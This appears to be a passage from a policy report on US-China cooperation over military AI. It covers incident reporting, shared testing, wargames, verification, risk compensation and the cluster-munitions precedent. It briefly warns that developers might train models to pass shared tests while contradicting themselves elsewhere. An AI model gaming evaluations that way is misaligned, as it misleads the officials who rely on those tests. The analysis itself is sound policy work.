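The easiest option is for each government to publish its own statement. Officials would show each other drafts in private, then release both texts on the same day. For example, each could say that its armed drones stand down on peacetime patrols if they lose contact with their operators. China would not have to endorse an American document, and reluctance to do that may be one reason it stayed out of the Political Declaration. The United States would get a public statement about how the PLA operates, rather than the general principles it has had from China so far.

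A government gives up little by making such a statement unless it later wants to break it. The statement can also be nearly worthless. In 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would no longer aim nuclear missiles at each other, but either military could have re-aimed its missiles within minutes, and neither could check where the other's were aimed. A government could also use its statement for propaganda by announcing a limit that its own weapons already meet and its rival's don't.

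Agreeing on terms takes longer, so officials could begin with cases instead of definitions. Each side would read the same 20 short descriptions of accidents and mark the ones it would want to hear about. Suppose both mark a drone that fires by mistake, but only China marks one that strays close to a Chinese island without firing. The two sides would then know to discuss the second case, without first agreeing on what "incident" means in two languages.

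Both sides would gain from fewer misunderstandings. Their answers would reveal which events alarm them most, and so a little about how they might react in a crisis. Each might also push for terms that cover its rival's weapons and leave out its own. China's five-part definition of an unacceptable weapon shows how much a definition can leave out, since it excludes almost every real weapon.

### Comparing test methods

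The exchange Bessent described concerns advanced AI models in general, not weapons. It could still help both militaries, because they use such models in staff work. Officials could run it without revealing secrets by having American and Chinese testers download the same open model, test it by their own methods and compare results.

American and Chinese teams might each test how often the same model changes its advice when an officer repeats a question. If the American team gets 20 percent and the Chinese team gets 40 percent, at least one method has a problem, or the two are measuring different things. Both teams could then improve their tests without revealing which models their armed forces use.

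AI safety talks also give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to former American officials cited in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). That is a good argument for persuading Congress, but Chinese officials can read it too. They may conclude that American questions about testing are meant to gather intelligence, and respond by sending delegates who know very little to the talks.

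Another risk is that developers train their models to pass the shared tests. A model might then give consistent advice on the 100 questions both sides know but contradict itself on others. Each military should therefore share the method but keep its questions private.

### Reporting incidents

Notification reveals more, because a government has to admit that something went wrong. Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes. A warning might protect the side at fault from retaliation and keep the other side from attacking because of a mistake. The government that sends it would face some embarrassment and reveal a few clues about where its technology fails.

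Deciding what to report is the hard part. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, relays a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN cited four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

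If this account is accurate, this was the kind of mistake that could cause a crisis, but China would have known about it only if American officials had disclosed that a chatbot nearly led troops onto a Chinese ship. Few governments would do that, so the channel will probably be used mostly for incidents the other side has already seen. Huxiu also reports that the two sides haven't settled who decides what counts as a serious threat.

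Fixed triggers would leave less room for argument. For instance, each side could promise to call whenever one of its armed drones is out of its operator's control within 20 kilometers of the other's forces. Either side could still abuse the channel by claiming a deliberate approach was a malfunction. It could also send so many trivial alerts that the other's officers stop paying attention, or keep demanding technical details to learn how a weapon works.

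In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent body called the U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. The two countries would use it to develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, set procedures for reporting incidents and review incidents afterward. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. The countries would handle accidents involving physical military systems through existing defense channels, adapted for AI.

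It makes sense to use defense channels for drone accidents, because an admiral with a drone out of control needs to reach another admiral, and Bessent, who has led the American side of the AI talks, is a finance official. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. China Daily reported in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that experts at Brookings discussed practical ways to run the dialogue in October.

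### A drone out of control near a Chinese ship

Suppose an armed American drone boat is patrolling the South China Sea when its navigation fails. The boat turns toward a Chinese destroyer 10 kilometers away and, at 40 kilometers an hour, will reach it in 15 minutes. The operator orders the boat to stop, but it doesn't respond.

| When | Who contacts whom | What the United States says | What it keeps secret |
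|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | The nearest American ship radios the destroyer | An uncrewed boat is out of control; here are its position and heading | Why it failed |
| Within 10 minutes | The Pentagon calls China's defense ministry | Nobody ordered the approach; the destroyer may disable the boat if it comes within a kilometer | The range of the boat's sensors |
| Within a day | American officials use the AI incident channel | A timeline of movements and radio calls, and whether similar boats are staying in port | The software and most of its records |
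| At the next regular meeting | Officers and testers from both sides talk | The general cause, such as a faulty update | The code |

The AI incident channel comes third because it would probably be too slow for the first 15 minutes. The radio call matters most, since the destroyer's captain will decide whether to shoot.

The captain may not believe the call, because a navy that sent the boat on purpose could say the same thing. How much a call should change the captain's mind depends on how often the United States would lie. Suppose it would call in 90 percent of real malfunctions and would also claim a malfunction in 50 percent of deliberate approaches. If the captain starts out 80 percent sure that the approach is an accident, the call should raise that to

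(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.88

The offer to let the destroyer disable the boat is much better evidence of a malfunction. A navy that wanted to attack the destroyer or test its defenses would rarely invite it to shoot first. Suppose the United States would make this offer in 90 percent of real malfunctions but only 5 percent of deliberate approaches.

| Chance that the approach is an accident | Calm day | Crisis |
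|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 80% | 30% |
| After a call that only claims a malfunction | 88% | 44% |
| After a call that also lets the destroyer disable the boat | 99% | 89% |

In a crisis, a captain who hears only the claim will still think an attack is more likely than an accident. If the offer is made too, the captain has good reason to wait until the boat comes closer.

The United States could lose the boat and its secrets by making this offer. If the destroyer disabled the boat, the destroyer's crew could tow it away and study it. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. The American navy should therefore decide before a patrol which boats it is willing to lose, since there will be no time to debate this once a boat is loose.

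Afterward, China may suspect that American officials have edited the boat's records. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. A hash function turns a file into a short code, and nobody can practically make a different file that produces the same code. The Pentagon could divide the records into sections and send China the code for each one within an hour. If it later released the section on steering, Chinese experts could confirm that nobody had changed it since the Pentagon sent the code. They would learn nothing about the other sections. But the codes can't show whether someone falsified the records before the codes were made, and they are no use if the records sink with the boat.

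### Exercises on invented scenarios

The two militaries could rehearse such a call. Organizers would invent two countries and their drones, give each team different information, and add a malfunction partway through. After the game, each team would explain how it had interpreted the other's messages. In the unofficial exercise that the International Crisis Group described, the Chinese team knew that a shootdown was an accident and didn't think to say so. A few games like that would be a much safer way to learn this lesson than a real incident at sea.

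Exercises reveal more than a shared glossary does because they show how officers think under pressure. A team that always waits for approval from its capital shows its rival how long a decision takes. Teams could also deliberately mislead each other, such as by acting more patient than their navy is. Retired officers and academics could play the first games, which would protect current plans but teach serving officers less.

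The teams could also limit the risk by switching sides, with American players running the Chinese fleet and Chinese players running the American one. Each team would then reveal mostly what it believes about its rival. Their mistakes might be the most useful result. For example, if the American players assume that a Chinese commander would treat a warning burst as harmless, the Chinese players can correct them.

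### Reciprocal commitments

Under a reciprocal commitment, each side limits its own actions as long as the other side does the same. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, announced similar steps eight days later. The two leaders did this without a treaty or inspections, although the United States later accused Russia of not keeping all of its promises.

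The United States could announce that its AI-controlled drone boats will need an operator's approval to fire within five kilometers of a Chinese ship in peacetime. It could try this for 90 days and continue if China announced the same rule. Each side's sailors would then be safer from a malfunction. But the boats would react more slowly, and a rival might exploit that by crowding or seizing them.

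A government could also cheat by leaving the approval step switched off, or by declaring peacetime over whenever it wanted. The best rules to start with are therefore those a navy would follow even if its rival cheated, and the operator-approval rule may be one of them.

### American law and domestic critics

The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000 bars the US defense secretary from authorizing military contacts that would endanger national security by inappropriately exposing the PLA to any of 12 subjects, including surveillance operations, joint warfighting experiments and "other advanced capabilities". The law exempts search and rescue and humanitarian work.

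The U.S. law limiting military contacts with China doesn't forbid talks about accidents, and the maritime talks have continued under it for years. Officials can also give the PLA a testing guidebook that is already public. But lawyers would probably object to showing Chinese officers a drone trial, and the law bars access to Defense Department laboratories if it would create a national security risk. Joint exercises fall in between, since a game with invented drones reveals far less than one with real ones. China's secrecy law, broadened in 2024, also makes it risky for Chinese experts to discuss their work with foreigners.

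Domestic politics may be a bigger obstacle. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described the talks as continuing while Trump publicly rejected the idea. Bessent's line about competition lets officials present human involvement as something the United States wants anyway. In the same interview, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models.

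So far, both governments have kept these talks separate from their rivalry. Washington tightened its chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, but the leaders still discussed AI. According to Huxiu, China also attended the September talks less than two weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. A crisis over Taiwan might end this separation, since China has suspended military talks over Taiwan before.

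### Whether verification has to come first

Testing and human control are hard to verify. In the 1980s, American and Soviet inspectors could count missiles, but a drone's human-approval step is a software setting that its owner can change in seconds. An inspector who finds it switched on can't know whether it will stay on.

Watching a trial helps only a little. If Chinese officers saw an American drone complete 20 flights without a failure, they could be 95 percent confident that it was at least 86 percent reliable under those conditions. But the Americans would have chosen the conditions and could install different software afterward.

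A rival can detect some cheating from response times. If a boat fires half a second after another vessel provokes it, no distant operator approved the shot. A slower response doesn't prove that a person was in control, because a programmer could add a ten-second delay to make an autonomous boat look supervised.

Those who want verification first have a strong historical example. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge germ weapons program. An unverified promise can leave the honest side worse off. This worry is greater for the United States because American cheating would be more likely to be exposed.

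The case for going ahead without verification is that many of these measures, unlike a ban on germ weapons, benefit a military whatever its rival does. Insisting on inspections would delay cooperation for years and might end it, because neither military wants foreigners examining its software. The incident channel doesn't need inspections either, because a captain can judge each warning by what the drone does next.

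Verification should come first when one side would gain a lot by cheating and the other couldn't detect it. One example would be a promise not to let drone swarms choose their own targets in a war over Taiwan. Each side would have a strong reason to break the promise, and the swarm might decide the battle before the other side found out.

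## Whether these measures make AI weapons more effective

A safety measure can work as intended and still do harm if it makes a weapon deadlier or leads an army to use it more often. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons and critics of cooperation with China agree on little else, but both worry about this.

### Reliability as a military advantage

People who test weapons tend to see reliability as a military advantage. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, said that whoever gets the edge in testing has "the edge on AI." He is quoted in *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024), a workshop report from ARLIS, a University of Maryland research center that works for the Pentagon. A report by CNAS (2025) likewise treats "safe and effective" AI as a single goal for designers, testers and operators. If they are right, rivals that help each other test their weapons will make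 any war between them deadlier.

Unreliability also keeps some weapons out of use. Amodei kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons largely for this reason. He also wanted oversight that does not exist yet, but a more reliable model would have removed much of his objection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, said that to use autonomous weapons, the military would have to overhaul its testing.

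Supporters of testing often make the same connection and welcome it. Three CNAS experts, Stokes, Scharre and Wallin, warned in the Breaking Defense article *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* that accidents could "sour the public on military AI, slowing adoption." People who want fewer AI weapons would see slower adoption as a benefit.

### When safer weapons cause more accidents

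Suppose an army flies 10,000 drone missions a year, and one in 1,000 ends in an attack on the wrong target. It should expect 10 wrong attacks a year. Better testing and retraining then cut the rate to one in 5,000. Because commanders now trust the drone more, they fly 100,000 missions a year. The army should then expect 20 wrong attacks a year, even though each mission is one-fifth as likely to end in one.

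If use grows by a factor of *u* and reliability improves by a factor of *r*, the number of failures changes by a factor of *u*/*r*, so it falls only if *u* is less than *r*. Here *u* is 10 and *r* is 5, so failures double. The army would have had fewer failures than before only if it had flown fewer than 50,000 missions.

This calculation overstates the harm if the new missions replace something worse. Suppose the army would otherwise have made the extra 90,000 attacks with artillery that hits the wrong target once in 1,000 times. The artillery would have hit the wrong target 90 times, while the drones do so 18 times. But if the army would not otherwise have attacked at all, the calculation understates the harm, because it leaves out everyone the drones kill on purpose.

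Economists call this kind of response to safety measures "risk compensation". The essay *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, which found that drivers largely made up for safer cars by driving more dangerously. The essay models a developer that weighs the benefits of a technology against the chance of disaster. Safety work makes a given amount of use less risky, so the developer uses the technology more. In the simplest case, twice as much safety work leads to twice as much use, and the chance of disaster stays the same. If the developer would be fairly content without the technology, safety work can raise the risk by making the technology worth using.

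The essay uses aviation as an example. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. But once people were flying about as much as they wanted to, further improvements did reduce crashes. An attack drone might go through similar stages, which can be illustrated with invented numbers.

| Wrong attacks per mission | Missions a year | Expected wrong attacks |
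|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 100,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 200,000 | 4 |

Rivalry can make the middle stages worse. *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, which presents a model by Robert Trager and colleagues, explains that competition often increases risk compensation.

### Whether better testing has led to wider use

The US Air Force's remotely piloted drones offer some evidence. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*, the Predator's annual flying hours tripled from about 79,000 in fiscal 2007 to 239,000 in fiscal 2011, while accident rates for the Air Force's drones fell. An Air Force engineer credited better design. In fiscal 2011 the drones had 13 accidents in the most serious category, or 3.8 per 100,000 flying hours.

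Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) found that accident rates fell sharply after each drone's introduction, partly because operators got more practice. In fiscal 2017, the Reaper flew a record 292,000 hours and had only four accidents in the most serious category, or about 1.4 per 100,000 hours. But the total number of drone accidents hardly changed, apparently because growing use offset most of the improvement.

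That doesn't show that safer drones caused the growth, because the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and would have wanted more drones anyway. These drones also had remote human pilots, and the figures mostly concern damaged aircraft, not attacks on the wrong target.

Experts say that testing encourages adoption, but they offer few measurements of the effect. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe trust and assurance as instrumental in winning over the people who will use military AI. An article in Lawfare says that verifiable testing "is supporting AI adoption around the world" by showing that systems comply with the law. No known study compares how quickly armies field well-tested and poorly tested AI weapons.

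Risk compensation also requires that developers were holding back before. In a comment on *Notes on risk compensation*, a reader argued that safety work is offset only where there is "meaningful restraint" to begin with. If developers are already going as fast as they can, making their systems safer reduces accidents without speeding up development.

The Pentagon's leaders show little of this restraint. They cut the testing office and then planned a command for autonomous warfare, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in February that their chief spokesman denied any interest in deploying autonomous weapons. Soldiers are more likely to hold back. The Chinese experts in the CSET study expected troops not to use a system they distrusted, and American troops would probably act the same way. Better testing may therefore affect how often units fly drones more than how many the Pentagon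 buys.

### The case for a ban

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even if the weapons never made a mistake. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of more than 270 organizations, considers unacceptable any weapon that reduces a person to "a data point for killing." A drone that correctly identifies every enemy soldier still reduces people in this way. The coalition wants a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, goes further and calls for a ban on all military use of AI.

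These groups also worry that talk of responsible use makes the weapons respectable. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* starts from the premise that military use of AI "can and should be ethical, responsible", so a government that endorses it accepts the point that campaigners dispute. Gizmodo's *Stop Killer Robot calls the Pentagon’s directive ‘the most backwards position’* quotes the coalition calling the first draft "toxic" and an attempt to undermine a treaty. The Arms Control Association's milder response was titled *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023).

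Human approval of attacks doesn't necessarily satisfy campaigners against autonomous weapons. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, Stop Killer Robots cites press reports that Israeli officers approved large numbers of software-generated targets in Gaza with minimal checks. The Israeli military says its analysts examine targets independently. The coalition argues that attacks with only nominal approval are close to attacks by autonomous weapons, and that existing principles are "too weak and vague" to protect civilians.

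### What happened with cluster munitions

An earlier dispute over cluster munitions shows how a reliability standard can become an argument for keeping a weapon. These weapons scatter many bomblets, some of which fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. A 2008 treaty banned nearly all cluster munitions, but the largest producers stayed out. In 2011 the United States, Russia, China and others backed a weaker agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) (2011) reported that it would have allowed newer ones if no more than 1 percent of their bomblets failed or if they had a single safeguard.

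Even a 1 percent failure rate can leave many unexploded bomblets if an army drops enough bombs. If each bomb scatters 200 bomblets, 1,000 bombs will leave 2,000 unexploded. Dropping only 100 bombs with a 5 percent failure rate would leave 1,000.

Both sides had good arguments. According to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*, the American delegation called the proposal "the only chance" of binding the major users and producers, and said it would ban more than 2 million weapons in the US stockpile. American officials said countries that had not joined the 2008 ban, and did not intend to, held 85 to 90 percent of the world's stockpiles, the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ reported. A diplomat from a country that had joined the ban doubted that anyone still meant to use the old weapons the proposal would prohibit. An Austrian official said the draft asked for a "seal of approval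 for continued use" of the weapons it would still allow.

Human Rights Watch's arms director said in *Cluster Bombs* (2011) that a proposed protocol on cluster munitions would have given "political and legal cover" to countries that wanted to keep using them. He had similarly criticized an earlier draft, which Human Rights Watch (2008) said would have provided "a sheen of legitimacy". Kimball wrote in *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol* that the later draft's core standards were weaker than those the United States already followed. More than 50 countries opposed that draft, and it failed.

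Later events don't settle who was right. The United States had planned that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that failed more than 1 percent of the time, but it abandoned the deadline in 2017 and sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023. A binding agreement might have made that harder, or it might have changed little, since countries could have delayed meeting its standard for 12 years after joining.

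Countries that already had a ban on cluster munitions were defending it against a weaker rule. But no treaty yet bans autonomous weapons, so an agreement on testing them would not weaken an existing ban. It could still make a future ban harder to win, because governments could cite their test results as proof that a ban is unnecessary.

### Whether testing help could strengthen a rival

National-security critics fear the opposite, that cooperation will strengthen the other side's weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines this objection for AI in general and points out that some safety techniques also improve performance. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful. Cooperation could also expose secrets, or let a rival hide a backdoor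 in jointly built software.

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of joint work. They judged that shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, were relatively low in risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. Research on verifying claims about AI systems also looked suitable. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations of models looked harder, though the researchers didn't rule them out. For weapons, this suggests that China and the United States could agree on how to report a drone accident far more easily than they could test a targeting model together.

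The invented numbers from the testing game can show when one state's testing becomes unwelcome to its rival. The tests were worth 2.4 units to the rival because they prevented stray attacks. Suppose they also make the drone more accurate, which would leave the rival 60 units worse off in a war. The rival then gains from the tests only if it puts the chance of war below 2.4/60, or 4 percent. If it thinks war is likelier than that, it would rather accept the stray attacks than face a more accurate drone. A rule that drones stand down when they lose contact on peacetime patrols doesn't leave the rival worse off in a war, so the rival gains from it however likely war is.

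Militaries may still have reason to share some test results. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) argue that others are more likely to believe a military that blames an accident on a weakness it has already disclosed. But they acknowledge that even allies hesitate to share information that might reveal how a military system works.

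### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the weapons will exist anyway, so they may as well be safe. This is largely true of the United States, China and Russia, which are all building them. In November the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The reply is weaker for smaller countries, many of which might accept a ban. By the time of the 2011 dispute, 111 countries had signed or ratified the treaty against cluster munitions, including 20 of NATO's 28 members and some of the biggest past users. The reply also leaves out how often the weapons are used. Even if China and the United States are certain to have armed drones, better testing could affect whether they fly them 10,000 times a year or 100,000.

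Stokes, Scharre and Wallin argue that accidents with military AI are in nobody's interest. This gives rivals a strong reason to cooperate where their forces meet, but it helps much less where only one side is powerful. If an army uses drones against insurgents in a remote province, its mistakes kill villagers who can't retaliate, and no rival has a stake in preventing those mistakes.

Reliable command also makes restraint possible. A government can't keep a ceasefire if its drones don't stop when ordered to, and it can't credibly promise to spare a port if its targeting software might attack the port by mistake. Campaigners for a ban should want existing weapons to have this kind of control, because many of them will remain in use regardless of any treaty. But the same control also makes drones more reliable at carrying out orders to attack.

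### Misuse and first strikes

None of these replies helps when a government wants to do harm. Suppose a ruler wants armed drones to fire on protesters. Soldiers sometimes refuse such orders, and a ruler who expects refusal may not give the order. Well-tested drones under firm central control remove that obstacle. Stop Killer Robots warned in its UN submission that AI could lower the political threshold for using force.

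Reliability could also make a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose a government is considering sending ten drones against ten enemy missile launchers, and wants to destroy them all because any survivor could fire back. If each drone succeeds 90 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. At 99 percent reliability, the chance is about 90 percent.

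The government could get the same result by sending two of the less reliable drones at each launcher, but an unexpected snowstorm might make both fail. Better testing makes the attack cheaper, because it takes fewer drones, and makes its outcome easier to predict. The other side can work this out too. It might spread out its launchers, which would make it safer, or plan to fire them at the first sign of an attack, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

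In both cases the weapons do what their commanders want, so abort functions and incident channels don't help.

### Which measures suit cooperation

The measures differ in what they do for a rival in peace and in war.

| Effect on the military that adopts it | Examples | Rival in peacetime | Rival in wartime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises combat performance | Better target recognition; resistance to decoys and jamming | Gains from fewer mistaken attacks | Loses, because more attacks succeed |
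| Mainly prevents accidents | Abort functions on patrol; encounter signals; notification | Gains | Is hardly affected |
| Slows use | Human approval of each attack; independent review before fielding | Gains time to explain a mistake | Gains, because attacks are slower or the weapon arrives later |

Testing can belong in any of the three rows, depending on what a military does with the results. If trials show that a drone fails in snow, the military can retrain it, which makes it a better weapon. The military can also forbid units to fly the drone in snow, which mainly prevents accidents, or keep it out of service until it passes, which delays its use.

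Measures that mainly prevent accidents suit cooperation best. China gains if an American drone boat signals that it is out of control, and the United States gives up almost no fighting power by adding the signal. Officials can discuss such measures without revealing how well a weapon finds its targets. These measures also have less effect on how often commanders use a weapon, though a navy that trusts its drone boats' abort function may send more of them on patrol.

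Measures that raise combat performance are poor subjects for joint work, because each military will pursue them alone and has reason to hope that its rival does them badly. Measures that slow the use of weapons are welcome to a rival, but a military that adopts them alone may lose time or battles. They can still work in a limited form, such as requiring an operator's approval before a drone fires, but only in peacetime. That requirement would have little effect on combat performance in war, so it counts as accident prevention.

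The legitimacy objection applies even to the easiest measures, since rules for encounters between armed drones assume that armed drones will be deployed. Negotiators could partly answer it by adding a sentence saying that the rules do not settle whether such weapons are lawful. They could also leave words such as "responsible" out of the title.

If talks cover only accident prevention, they will do little for civilians in places where American and Chinese forces never meet. Those civilians depend more on accurate target recognition, careful human approval and independent review. Such talks would also leave both sides free to build drone forces large and reliable enough for a surprise attack. Arms control, such as a limit on how many armed drones each side keeps within range of the other, would address that danger more directly.

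Governments that want a ban don't have to wait for these talks. Kimball recalls that slow progress on cluster munitions led some countries to negotiate their treaty outside the convention, which requires consensus, and Løvold argues that governments serious about AI weapons will now have to do the same. The United States, Russia and China would probably stay out at first, as they did with cluster munitions. A treaty could still restrain the countries that joined, while the United States and China worked to keep their drones from starting a war by accident.
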